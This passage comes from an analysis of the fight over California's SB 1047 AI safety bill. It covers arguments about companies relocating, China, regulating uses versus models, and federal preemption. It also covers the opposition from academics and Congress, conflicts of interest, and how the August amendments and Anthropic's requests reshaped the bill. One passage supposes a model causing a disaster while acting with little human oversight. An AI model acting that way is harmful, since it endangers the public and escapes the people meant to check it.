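Y Combinator predicted that companies would leave California because those based elsewhere would be "free from this burden as written", which it wrote would create a "massive incentive" to move. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. A company that moved to Austin and kept selling to Californians would have gained no exemption. Fortune (2024) reported that when OpenAI raised the threat again in August, Wiener called it a "tired argument".

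Wiener compared SB 1047 to California's privacy law, which expressly covers companies that do business in the state, but the bill's final text did not include that rule. It defined a developer as a person who trains a covered model, with no mention of location. Andreessen Horowitz pointed to this omission and to courts' presumption that a state's laws stop at its borders, and argued that developers could therefore avoid the bill by moving.

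A court would probably have applied the bill to a company that moved to Texas but still offered its model to Californians, because the company would still be acting in California and the bill restricted what developers could release. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) understood the July text to cover companies "training or providing" covered models in California. The duties that applied before training were less certain to cover a company that trained its model in Texas. It could have argued that California had no authority over that work, although legislators could have removed the doubt by adding one sentence to the bill.

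A company could also have stayed in California but withheld its models from the state's residents. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that Meta and Apple had recently held back AI products in the European Union, which shows that companies sometimes give up customers to avoid regulation. But Apple was objecting to the EU's competition rules for large technology companies, not to an AI safety law, and it released its AI features there in 2025. Withholding a model from California would also have been awkward for companies with headquarters and thousands of employees in the state.

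The firm's evidence that businesses were already leaving was mixed. It reported that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs. It also mentioned Tesla's move to Texas, though Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, later endorsed SB 1047. Companies move for many reasons, including taxes and housing costs, so these examples are weak evidence about the effect of an AI safety law. In the same letter, the firm said the AI industry was creating jobs in California "at record scale".

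Wiener preferred the example of the 2018 privacy law. According to CalMatters, he told founders at Y Combinator that technology companies had said "everyone was going to leave California" over that law, and it did not happen. The comparison is useful but imperfect, since the privacy law regulated how companies handled personal data, not whether they could release a product.

SB 53 is a closer test. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and no leading AI developer is known to have left California because of it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had the strongest public models in late 2026, are all based in the state. But SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047, and Senator Scott Wiener's office presented it as a way to turn developers' voluntary commitments into law. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It does not require outside audits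 or a shutdown capability, and penalties cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The absence of known departures under SB 53 makes the warnings about SB 1047 less believable but does not disprove them.

#### Competition with China

The argument about China depended on how much the bill would have slowed American developers. Wiener said they had already promised to do the safety testing it required. If they were keeping that promise, the bill would have added paperwork and legal risk but little delay. If they were not, complying with the bill would have slowed them more, and the case for making the promise binding would have been stronger.

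Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told CalMatters that if SB 1047 passed, open models from overseas, probably China, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, and Chinese open models still took the lead in 2025, though passing the bill might have widened the gap.

### Regulating models or their uses

Some opponents understood the bill but thought it regulated the wrong thing. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, agreed with Yann LeCun that laws should govern applications of AI. Ng compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He wrote that if motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful.

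Dean Ball made a similar point with his example of the hacker's email. The example was misleading about perjury, but Ball also asked how a developer could tell that a request for a professional-sounding email was part of an attack. Punishing the person who sends the email knowing what it is for seems fairer than blaming a company that cannot see its purpose.

Andreessen Horowitz added that federal law already prohibits biological weapons and attacks on computers, and that technology regulation usually begins when a company offers a product to the public. SB 1047 would have imposed duties before training started. Engine argued that rules based on computing power would not last as long as rules about harmful outputs and risky applications. Such rules were a realistic alternative. Colorado's AI legislation, which Foley & Lardner contrasted with SB 1047, regulates AI by business sector or application.

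The compute threshold strengthened this objection because it applied regardless of a model's purpose. A large enough weather-forecasting model would have needed a safety protocol and a yearly audit, just like a general-purpose chatbot that could answer questions about viruses.

Supporters replied that California could regulate both. In an August 11 letter to Representative Zoe Lofgren, Wiener (2024) listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature, including limits on election deepfakes and a requirement to assess the effects of automated decision tools. He added that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of those bills. Their opposition cast doubt on how much they wanted laws on how AI is used, though it did not answer Ng's argument.

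Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told CalMatters that the bill would hold AI companies to the same standards as makers of "pretty much all other products". Ford isn't liable when someone uses a Mustang to rob a bank, but it has to make sure the car's brakes work. Under SB 1047, a developer's liability would likewise have depended on whether it had been careful, not simply on whether someone had misused its model.

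Ng's comparison also overlooks that a developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with a bomb and test how well the refusals work, whereas a motor has no comparable safeguard. Only the developer can protect the weights from thieves before release. If a model causes a disaster while acting with little human oversight, there may be no malicious user to punish.

Ng and Ball had the better argument on fraud, deepfakes and biased hiring, because the harm depends on what someone does with the model, and courts can punish the culprit or compensate the victims. Their argument is weaker for mass casualties, because punishment afterwards comes too late. Midha's demand to free model developers from all liability went further than their argument requires, since it would excuse even a developer that ignored its own alarming test results.

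### Congress or California

OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle frontier AI safety. It raised concerns about national security expertise and noted that decisions about open models overlap with export controls and investment rules, which states do not run. It compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which it said were regulated mainly at the federal level. Another objection was that SB 1047 would have affected companies and customers across the country, most of whom could not vote for California's legislators.

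Congress could have overridden all or part of the bill at any time by passing a federal law. The bill would also have required developers to consider guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Wiener doubted that Congress would act. He told Lofgren that, apart from banning TikTok, it had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share data". He left out the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidized semiconductor factories, but Congress had failed to pass a general privacy law or write net neutrality into law. The federal bills that OpenAI said it supported concerned the AI Safety Institute, access to research computing, and education, and none would have required a developer to test a model before release.

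Later events supported Wiener's doubts. In its August letter, NVCA had cited President Biden's executive order, which required some developers to share safety test results with the government, as a reason California did not need its own rules. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That year, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. California House Democrats objected to it in a letter to Senate leaders, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. When SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Congress had still not passed a safety law for frontier models.

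The warning about a patchwork of state laws was partly right. Legislators in New York and Illinois also wrote some of the country's first AI safety laws, after SB 53, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. New York's governor signed that state's law in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. Developers now have to follow more than one state's rules, but much of what New York requires resembles what California already does.

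## Academics and members of Congress who joined the opposition

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, criticized SB 1047 in *Fortune* on August 6, 2024. By August 16, a group of University of California researchers, eight House Democrats and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had also come out against it. Li and the politicians said they wanted AI legislation but opposed this bill.

### Fei-Fei Li's op-ed

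Li co-directs Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute and led the creation of ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs that helped start the modern AI boom. Li (2024) predicted in *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem* that SB 1047 would be especially bad for "the public sector, academia, and 'little tech'".

She argued that developers cannot predict every use of a model, so the bill would make them act defensively. She said the kill switch would discourage programmers from building on open models that somebody might later delete, and that students and university researchers, who have far less data and computing power than companies, would lose models they need to study. She also wrote that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

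Her most persuasive argument was about universities. Academics depended on companies such as Meta to publish the weights of large models, and they could have lost access if the law made Meta more cautious. She was less convincing when she warned that universities might have to comply with the bill if governments funded them better. She described the threshold as a certain amount of computing power "or" a cost of $100 million. The July text required both, so the bill would have covered a university only if it spent more than $100 million on computing for a single model.

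Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, replied to Li in an open letter. He pointed out that the bill concerned only critical harms and required only "reasonable safeguards" against them, and complained that her essay conveyed almost none of this. Yoshua Bengio, one of the bill's best-known supporters, answered in the same magazine on August 15 with *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024). He wrote that he had "enormous respect" for Li's science but disagreed with her about the bill. The August amendments removed the basis for Li's kill-switch argument.

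### The researchers' letters

The University of California statement appeared in the same week as Li's op-ed. According to CalChamber, it was signed by faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from seven of the university's campuses, along with postdocs and students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. CalChamber listed the campuses but did not say how many people signed. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology also wrote an open letter against the bill.

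The University of California group feared that companies would release fewer open models for academics to study, and it considered the bill's exceptions for open-weight models inadequate. It went further than Li by also objecting to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment". If nobody can reliably measure whether a model is dangerous, a company cannot show that it has tested the model properly, and a court cannot easily judge whether it did.

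Four supporters of the bill drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but thought the risks "probable and significant enough" to justify safety tests. They called the bill "remarkably light-touch" because developers would assess their own models and would not need a license. They thought a law could require companies to make a reasonable effort while the science improved. The risk of this approach is that an unreliable test can make a dangerous model look safe.

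Three Berkeley computer science professors, Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, headed the signatories of *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, a web petition that opponents sent to Newsom in September. It had 228 signatures, but at least four people signed twice, and only about 20 signatories listed a university affiliation. Most of the others were founders, investors and engineers from the technology industry. Three worked for Andreessen Horowitz or its cryptocurrency arm.

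Some signatories added comments. Gonzalez wrote that AI safety research itself depends on open models. William Wang, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, feared that the bill would divert money from core academic programs. He didn't explain how, though he may have meant CalCompute, which the bill did not fund.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that companies would copy one another's safety practices because that is the easiest way to convince a court that they were careful. New methods would then seem legally risky. His worry had a basis in the final bill, which required courts to compare a developer's protocol with those of similar companies. But courts already consider common practice in negligence cases, and carmakers still invent new safety features.

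### Ties between professors and companies

Li had also founded World Labs, a startup that builds AI models of three-dimensional spaces. Newspapers had reported in July that Andreessen Horowitz was among its investors, and World Labs confirmed this in September. The startup had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). The note about Li beside her op-ed described her as a computer scientist and "the Godmother of AI" but did not mention World Labs.

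An opinion article in The Guardian accused her of having "parroted" the firm's misleading claims without disclosing the connection. Lovely added in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that Pelosi and the eight House members had cited her op-ed without mentioning the connection either.

Li or *Fortune* should have disclosed the investment, because readers deciding how far to trust an expert on a bill would want to know that the bill's loudest opponent had put money into her company. But the investment does not show that the firm asked her to write the op-ed, or that she did not believe what she wrote. Her institute had been asking the government for public computing power for academics since 2020, well before World Labs existed. World Labs was also unlikely to have to comply soon, since building one covered model would have used more than 40% of the money it had raised.

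Other academics who opposed the bill had business interests too. Yann LeCun signed the September petition as a New York University professor and left out his job at Meta. Stoica and Zaharia signed as Berkeley professors, although both had co-founded Databricks, which had released an open-weight model that year. Andrew Ng ran an investment fund, as KQED noted in *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*.

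The financial interests of the bill's supporters matter too. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, helped write SB 1047 while advising Elon Musk's xAI on safety, according to The American Prospect. He has said that xAI pays him one dollar a year and he owns no shares in it. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses and could have gained customers from a law requiring safety tests. After critics pointed this out in July 2024, he said he would give up his stake. That removed the financial interest, but he had already had a conflict while the bill was moving through the legislature.

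Stuart Russell, one of the four professors who wrote in support, runs a Berkeley research center that relies partly on donors worried about AI catastrophes. A law based on those worries would have raised the standing of his field. Geoffrey Hinton worked for Google until 2023, but Google opposed the bill, so that connection gave him no obvious reason to support it. These connections do not make the supporters' arguments wrong, just as Li's connection to World Labs does not make hers wrong. Readers could check most of their factual claims against the text of the bill.

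### Zoe Lofgren's letter and Wiener's reply

Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from San Jose, wrote to Wiener about the bill on August 7 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She acknowledged that she rarely contacted the California legislature, but said she felt obliged to write because she was the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for AI and because the bill had moved faster than she expected.

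Her main objection was that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". Developers had no standard tests for determining with confidence whether a model might cause a critical harm, yet the bill would hold them liable. She also wrote that the bill required companies to follow guidance from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that did not yet exist. This was inaccurate, because the bill required developers only to consider such guidance, and NIST had published a draft in July.

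Lofgren cited a July report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, recommended monitoring open-weight models for new dangers but not restricting them yet. The report was good evidence that the federal government saw no urgent need to limit the open models of 2024. It was less directly relevant to SB 1047, which would not have covered any of those models.

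She also thought the bill neglected misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses. She supported CalCompute and the bill's whistleblower protections, but asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study.

Wiener answered four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (SafeSecureAI, 2024). He wrote that he had not heard her concerns until his staff received the letter. He called her remark about the bill's speed "somewhat puzzling", since he had announced the bill nearly a year earlier.

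He wrote that SB 1047 was aimed at new pathogens and attacks on power grids or banks, not far-fetched "Terminator" scenarios, and that President Biden's executive order on AI discussed the same dangers. He argued that legislators who waited for complete clarity on the missing standards would never pass anything. He replied to the charge that he had ignored everyday harms by saying that Congress often combines many subjects in one large bill, while California usually handles them one at a time.

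That last answer was good, given the other AI bills then before the legislature. His answer on standards was only partly satisfying. Legislators often have to act before the science is settled, but they don't always attach penalties of tens of millions of dollars.

### Khanna and the eight Democrats

Ro Khanna, who represented Santa Clara and other parts of Silicon Valley, issued a statement on August 13. He agreed that the country needed AI legislation but feared that the bill would be "punishing of individual entrepreneurs and small businesses", according to the text in Opportunity Now's *SB 1047's AI regulations will turn off innovation*. Like many opponents, he did not mention the bill's cost threshold. He wanted labels on AI-generated products, stronger privacy rules and "serious antitrust provisions" so that people would not depend on one or two platforms.

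Two days later, eight of California's 40 House Democrats, including Lofgren and Khanna, jointly asked Newsom to veto the bill. Lofgren, Khanna and Anna Eshoo, who represented Palo Alto, were from Silicon Valley. The others were Scott Peters from San Diego, Ami Bera from the Sacramento area, Tony Cárdenas and Nanette Barragán from Los Angeles, and Lou Correa from Orange County.

The eight members of Congress called their letter "somewhat unusual", according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. They were asking a governor of their own party to reject a Democratic state senator's bill, and the Assembly had not yet voted on it.

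Much of the letter repeated Lofgren's points about immature science and hypothetical risks. The members also argued that developers could not control what people did with a model without undermining users' rights, "including their privacy rights", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). This concern was reasonable, because a company would have to watch what its customers do to prevent all misuse. But the bill did not require complete control, and companies that sell access to their models already monitor for abuse.

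The members were criticizing the bill as it stood before the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved Wiener's August amendments. After considering the changes, Lofgren and Eshoo still urged Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas to reject the bill. They welcomed the added "flexibility and clarity" and a new requirement for public reporting, but called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024).

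They preferred to prevent biological and chemical attacks through federal controls on the physical tools an attacker would need. They also noted that if California kept a dangerous model from public release, a developer in another state could still post it online for Californians to download. This did limit what any single state could do, though most American companies able to train such a model did business in California.

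Lofgren and Eshoo also feared that the bill would stop small companies from competing, yet they worried that only a few large firms would have to comply and that those firms could therefore gain too much influence over regulators. They suggested giving small firms a way to meet the same requirements, though the bill would have imposed none on most small firms.

The members of Congress gave more persuasive reasons for getting involved. They wrote that they had defended California's privacy and clean air laws when others in Washington wanted to override them, but that AI was different because only the federal government could negotiate international rules. Their position would have been stronger if Congress had been close to passing its own rules.

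In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to the eight members of Congress and Pelosi, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told them to write a federal law if they thought states should not act. He accused them of repeating industry talking points, "intentional or unintentional". He also quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley expert on Silicon Valley's economy, who expected the region to cope with "reasonable regulation that carries a small burden of compliance".

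### Pelosi and Obernolte

Pelosi's August 16 statement gave less detail. She called SB 1047 "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*. She supported that judgment mainly by citing Lofgren's letter, the eight members and Li, whom she recommended as a guide to "a better path". Her statement was hardly a separate assessment of the bill, but it added a very powerful opponent.

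Pelosi wrote that legislation should instead allow "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate". Wiener responded that he had "enormous respect" for Pelosi but "respectfully and strongly" disagreed, because the bill applied only to the largest developers, TechCrunch reported the same month.

The American Prospect found no earlier case of Pelosi opposing a fellow Democrat's state bill in her decades in Congress. San Francisco Mayor London Breed, a longtime ally of Wiener, also asked for more work on the bill, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*.

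Jay Obernolte was the best-known Republican among the bill's congressional critics. He had a master's degree in AI, had served in the California Assembly and co-chaired the House task force on AI. He preferred one national framework to separate state laws, and in 2025 he supported the proposed moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The task force's other co-chair, California Democrat Ted Lieu, did not sign the eight Democrats' letter against the bill.

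### Which arguments came from industry

The members of Congress made several of the same arguments as the companies, including the CalChamber coalition's March warnings about downstream misuse, open models and companies leaving California. Lofgren also cited Meta's decision to withhold an AI model in Europe, an example Andreessen Horowitz had used five days earlier. She argued that no entrepreneur would build on a model its developer could switch off, and Li had published a similar argument the day before.

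This does not prove that she copied anyone. Meta's decision had been in the news in July, and a footnoted letter from a congressional committee probably took longer than a day to write. The idea that open models help research was also common outside industry. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, opposed SB 1047 for similar reasons, and Lofgren and Eshoo cited its 2023 statement on AI and openness.

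Opponents in Congress also made arguments that a technology lobbyist would be unlikely to make. Lofgren wanted lawmakers to pay attention to discrimination, lost jobs and environmental damage, all of which could mean more regulation for AI companies. Khanna's antitrust proposal threatened the largest of them. Lofgren and Eshoo praised the whistleblower protections that big companies avoided discussing, and mentioned news reports that OpenAI had illegally stopped staff from raising safety concerns.

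Industry groups soon used the members' statements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and Khanna in its August 22 letter to Newsom, and CalChamber added Pelosi to its list of prominent opponents in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes*.

When Newsom vetoed the bill, Lofgren repeated that AI regulation should be based on "empirical data" and belonged at the federal level, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, then asked Pelosi and members who had sought the veto to pass the parts of the bill they liked. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* listed whistleblower protection among those parts. Obernolte and Lieu introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers in 2025.

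### Donations, contacts and rivalry

Critics of the campaign suspected that money had influenced the members. The American Prospect calculated that Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna had together received $2.7 million from leading AI companies and investors, and another $1.5 million from software companies in trade groups that opposed the bill. Google was the largest source, at nearly $1 million. The calculation used OpenSecrets data on the top 20 contributors over each member's career.

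These figures include donations from the companies' employees, many of whom lived in the three members' districts. They also cover whole careers, and Lofgren and Eshoo had each been in Congress for about 30 years. The $4.2 million is roughly $60,000 per member for each year in office, and most of it was given before SB 1047 existed. Eshoo and Cárdenas were about to retire and had no more House campaigns to fund. The donations show that the members had long-standing links to the industry, but they are weak evidence of why any of them signed a letter in August 2024.

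The American Prospect also reported that Lofgren's daughter worked on Google's legal team. During an earlier dispute over antitrust bills, Lofgren had said that her daughter worked on contracts and that the job did not influence her own decisions, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Democrat Opponent Of Anti-Big Tech Bills*. Pelosi's household owned $16 million to $80 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia at the end of 2023. That gave her family an interest in the industry's success, but SB 1047 would have cost companies of that size very little.

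There is little public evidence of direct coordination. KQED wrote that the bill's opponents had "rallied" Lofgren, Khanna and Pelosi but did not say who had approached them. Lofgren and Eshoo told Rivas that their staff were in constant contact with academics, civil society, companies of all sizes, open-source developers and venture capitalists. They said they had reached their view largely by consulting the Science Committee's Democratic staff, many of whom were scientists and engineers.

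Politico reported speculation that Pelosi had attacked the bill to weaken Wiener, who was expected to run for her San Francisco seat when she retired, possibly against her daughter Christine. Astral Codex Ten relayed similar speculation from the bill's supporters about a quiet campaign against him. Nobody has produced evidence for this theory. Pelosi told KQED that the people behind the story "don't know what they're talking about" and that her position had "nothing to do with elections".

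Pelosi's statement on SB 1047 is easy to explain as support for Lofgren, a colleague whose committee handled AI. Her later rivalry with Wiener is weak evidence of her motives in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Prominent California Senator Makes Bid for Pelosi House Seat* (2025) reported that Wiener entered the race for Pelosi's House seat in October 2025, while she was still deciding whether to run again. This annoyed her, according to the columnist C.W. Nevius, who wrote that Wiener had promised to wait and suggested that Pelosi might have wanted to pass the seat to her daughter.

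Wiener won the seat in November 2026. A political committee called Abundant Future spent $4.7 million to support him or oppose his rivals, according to Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology money in elections. Companies including Meta and OpenAI, or their executives, gave him $24,600. Lofgren received $52,500 from a similar group that included Google, Andreessen Horowitz and Meta.

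## What the opponents changed in the bill

On August 15, two weeks before the final votes, Wiener accepted amendments that rewrote large parts of SB 1047. They removed the planned Frontier Model Division and stopped the state from fining developers for violations that had harmed nobody and posed no imminent danger. Pluribus News' *AI ‘doomsday’ bill survives crucial Calif. test* described the amendments as "designed to calm industry critics", but most of the critics stayed opposed. Among the leading AI developers that had asked for changes or fought the bill, only Anthropic became more favorable to it.

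### The July and final texts

The table compares the July 3 text on LegiScan with the final bill. Wiener also dropped the perjury clause and narrowed the shutdown and fine-tuning rules.

| Subject | July 3 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division | A new state office that would review certificates, issue guidance and charge developers fees | No Division; an existing agency takes over its main tasks |
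| Board of Frontier Models | Five members, who supervise the Division | Nine members, who approve the agency's regulations and guidance |
| Fines before any harm | For any violation from 2026 | Only if a violation poses an imminent threat to public safety |
| Court orders before any harm | Only if a model poses an imminent threat to public safety | No such condition |
| Safety standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
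| Rules for auditors | Guidance | Binding regulations |
| Safety protocols | Developers send them to the Division | Developers publish them with redactions |
| Prices for computing and model access | Uniform public price lists | No requirement |

#### The Division and the Board

Opponents got the Division removed from the bill, but the state kept much of the Division's power. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the Government Operations Agency would take over the Division's three most important tasks: updating the compute thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors.

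The final text also dropped other tasks planned for the Division. It would have published anonymized reports of safety incidents, advised the governor on when AI might justify declaring a state of emergency, and reviewed developers' yearly certificates and published a summary. Under the final text, developers would instead have sent similar statements to the attorney general, who would have had no duty to review them.

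The changes gave the state more control over audits, because the agency's rules would have bound auditors, whereas the Division could only have advised them on good practice. The first audits were due in 2026, but the agency had until January 1, 2027, to issue the rules. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* pointed out that the agency's safety guidance for developers would not have been mandatory.

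The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had put the Division under the Board of Frontier Models in June, but TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* later presented the Board as the Division's replacement. The August amendments added seats for experts in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also let the Board block the agency's regulations and guidance. One seat was for someone from the AI industry, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the Board regulated, so a Google employee with Google shares could not have served.

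#### Suing before harm occurs

The new limit on fines was probably the opponents' biggest gain. If a company had spent $200 million on computing to train a model but never written a safety protocol, the July text would have let the attorney general seek a penalty of up to $20 million, even if the model had harmed nobody. Under the final text, the company would have owed no penalty unless its violation caused injury, death, or property loss or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to be catastrophic, but Brookings still judged that the change "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill.

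Wiener loosened the rules on court orders at the same time. The attorney general would no longer have had to wait for harm or an imminent risk before asking a judge to make the company write a protocol. Calvin noted that California courts grant injunctions only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury, so the attorney general would not have won one easily. But a company that defied an injunction would have been in contempt of court.

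#### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

The final text replaced "reasonable assurance," which concerned how confident a developer could be in the result, with "reasonable care," which concerns how the developer behaves. Suppose a company runs the best tests available, but nobody yet knows how to tell whether a model could help someone design a virus. The July text might have stopped the company from starting to train the model, because the company's protocol could not provide the required assurance. Under the final text, the company would have met the standard by doing what a careful developer would do in its position. It still could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

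The amended bill listed four things for a court to consider:

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks

Most of these factors were already in the July text, which required the Division to include them in proposed jury instructions. The state's Judicial Council could have declined to adopt those instructions. The amendment put the factors in the law itself.

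Courts have applied reasonable care for centuries, so developers would have had a better idea of what the law required. Brookings thought the likely result was "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment". It also suspected that a misreading had contributed to the change. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology had objected that it was "virtually impossible" to give the degree of confidence they thought the bill demanded, although the text said reasonable assurance did not mean certainty.

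Some of the other August amendments made the bill stricter. The exception for harm from publicly accessible information now covered only information that an ordinary person could reasonably get. Calvin gave the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers into instructions for a biological weapon. The bill would now clearly cover harm from those instructions, even though every paper was public.

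### What Anthropic asked for

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill in its current form but would if legislators made all its proposed changes. It mainly objected that the state would enforce safety standards before anyone knew which ones worked. Anthropic had spent months writing its own safety policy, and it found "many ambiguities" when it first applied the policy to a product launch.

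Anthropic proposed an approach it called deterrence. A developer would have to publish a safety protocol and be honest about following it, but could decide its contents. If a substandard protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

Anthropic thought this would appeal to people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe, since they could ignore risks they did not believe in "at their own peril". This is the weakest part of the proposal, because a company that misjudges the risk of a biological weapon endangers other people too. The damages could also exceed what the company can pay.

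The final bill met about half of Anthropic's requests in full:

| Anthropic's request | Adopted? | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes | Another agency takes over some of its powers |
| Consider a protocol's quality when judging reasonable care | Yes | One of four factors |
| Remove criminal penalties | Yes | No perjury clause |
| Have developers publish their protocols | Yes | Redactions allowed |
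| Drop the uniform pricing rules | Yes | No pricing rules |
| Allow testing before the required safety assessment | Yes | Exception for training and evaluation |
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophes | Partly | Fines limited, injunctions not |
| Stop requiring exact test plans before training | Partly | General procedure before training, details of tests before release |
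| Narrow the whistleblower rules and exclude contractors | Partly | Contractors covered, but they can use the developer's reporting channel |
| Let the state only raise the compute threshold | No | State can raise or lower it |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | No | Checks remain |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | No | 72 hours |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | No | Category remains |

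Legislators restricted fines more than Anthropic had requested. Anthropic's proposal would have let the state act against a company simply for having no safety protocol. The final bill allowed only an injunction in that case, unless there was harm or imminent danger.

Anthropic's interests may have influenced its list. It was one of the few companies that would have had to comply, and lighter rules would have saved it money. Amazon and Google, which had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, would also have benefited from dropping the identity checks, since both rent out computing power. Anthropic argued that the checks duplicated existing federal requirements, but the federal rule on identifying cloud customers was still a proposal.

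#### Amodei's letter to Newsom

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, assessed the amended bill in an August 21 letter to Newsom. He wrote that the company considered the new text "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and believed that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain that they did (Anthropic, 2024).

Amodei expected the cost of compliance to be manageable for companies like Anthropic. He thought the main benefits were that developers would have to adopt safety protocols and tell the truth about them, and that the threat of liability would give them a reason to make the protocols work. He thought AI could enable serious misuse within one to three years.

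He still worried about injunctions and the agency's power over audits. Auditors would have checked whether a developer had taken reasonable care, so binding rules for auditors might have restored some of the detailed state control that Anthropic had objected to in July. He also partly blamed the bill's supporters for the strength of the opposition, because they had realized too late how much unnecessary rules could hurt their cause.

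In the letter, Amodei set out the bill's pros and cons but did not ask Newsom to sign it. This was not quite an endorsement, so Astral Codex Ten slightly overstated Anthropic's position when it wrote that the company "ultimately came out in support".

### Negotiation and opposition

Anthropic's goals in negotiating differed from those of the campaign to defeat the bill. Anthropic wanted developers to share liability for some catastrophes that other people caused with their models. It accepted that courts should not blame a laptop manufacturer when a terrorist plans an attack on a laptop, but argued that AI is different because developers can train a model to refuse. Midha of Andreessen Horowitz wanted no liability for model developers at all, so the bill would have been unacceptable to him even if Wiener had accepted every one of Anthropic's requests.

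The campaign probably helped Anthropic get the changes it wanted. CalChamber's coalition had complained about vague standards since March, and Wiener had said in July that he might drop the Division. Calvin credited several changes to "stakeholders" without naming them, and said both startups and larger companies had objected to the pricing rules. Tech Policy Press (2024) attributed the amendments to "industry engagement". Brookings, however, credited Anthropic with the limit on the attorney general's power to act before harm occurs.

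The most likely explanation is that the opponents made Wiener want a compromise, and Anthropic gave him one he could use. It had proposed specific changes and offered its support in return. CalChamber made no such offer because it wanted the bill to fail.

### Who changed position

Anthropic had hoped its amendments would bring in "a wider range of stakeholders", but they did not win over the bill's main opponents. Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the changes "window dressing", TechCrunch reported. The firm's long August 2 letter addressed the July text, and the firm is not known to have published a similarly detailed analysis of the final text. Y Combinator is not known to have revised its June letter either. Astral Codex Ten counted Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, among the influential opponents who remained.

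OpenAI announced its opposition after the amendments, in a letter dated the same day as Amodei's. It wanted federal regulation instead, so no change to a state bill could have satisfied it. Amodei agreed that federal regulation might be best in theory, but he doubted that Congress would act in time.

In June, Meta's Rob Sherman wrote that the bill would make AI less safe, endanger open-source models, create conflicting rules and "rely on standards that do not exist" (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024). The change to reasonable care partly addressed the complaint about standards, since courts could compare a developer's precautions with those of its competitors. But KQED reported in September that Google and other big technology companies still objected to the testing requirements, how the state would enforce them and the effect on code sharing.

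The trade groups mostly repeated their objections after Wiener rewrote the bill. NVCA had objected to the earlier version "as currently written", but it still wanted a veto of the new one and did not say which provisions remained unacceptable. CalChamber was more consistent, since it had opposed the whole bill from the start.

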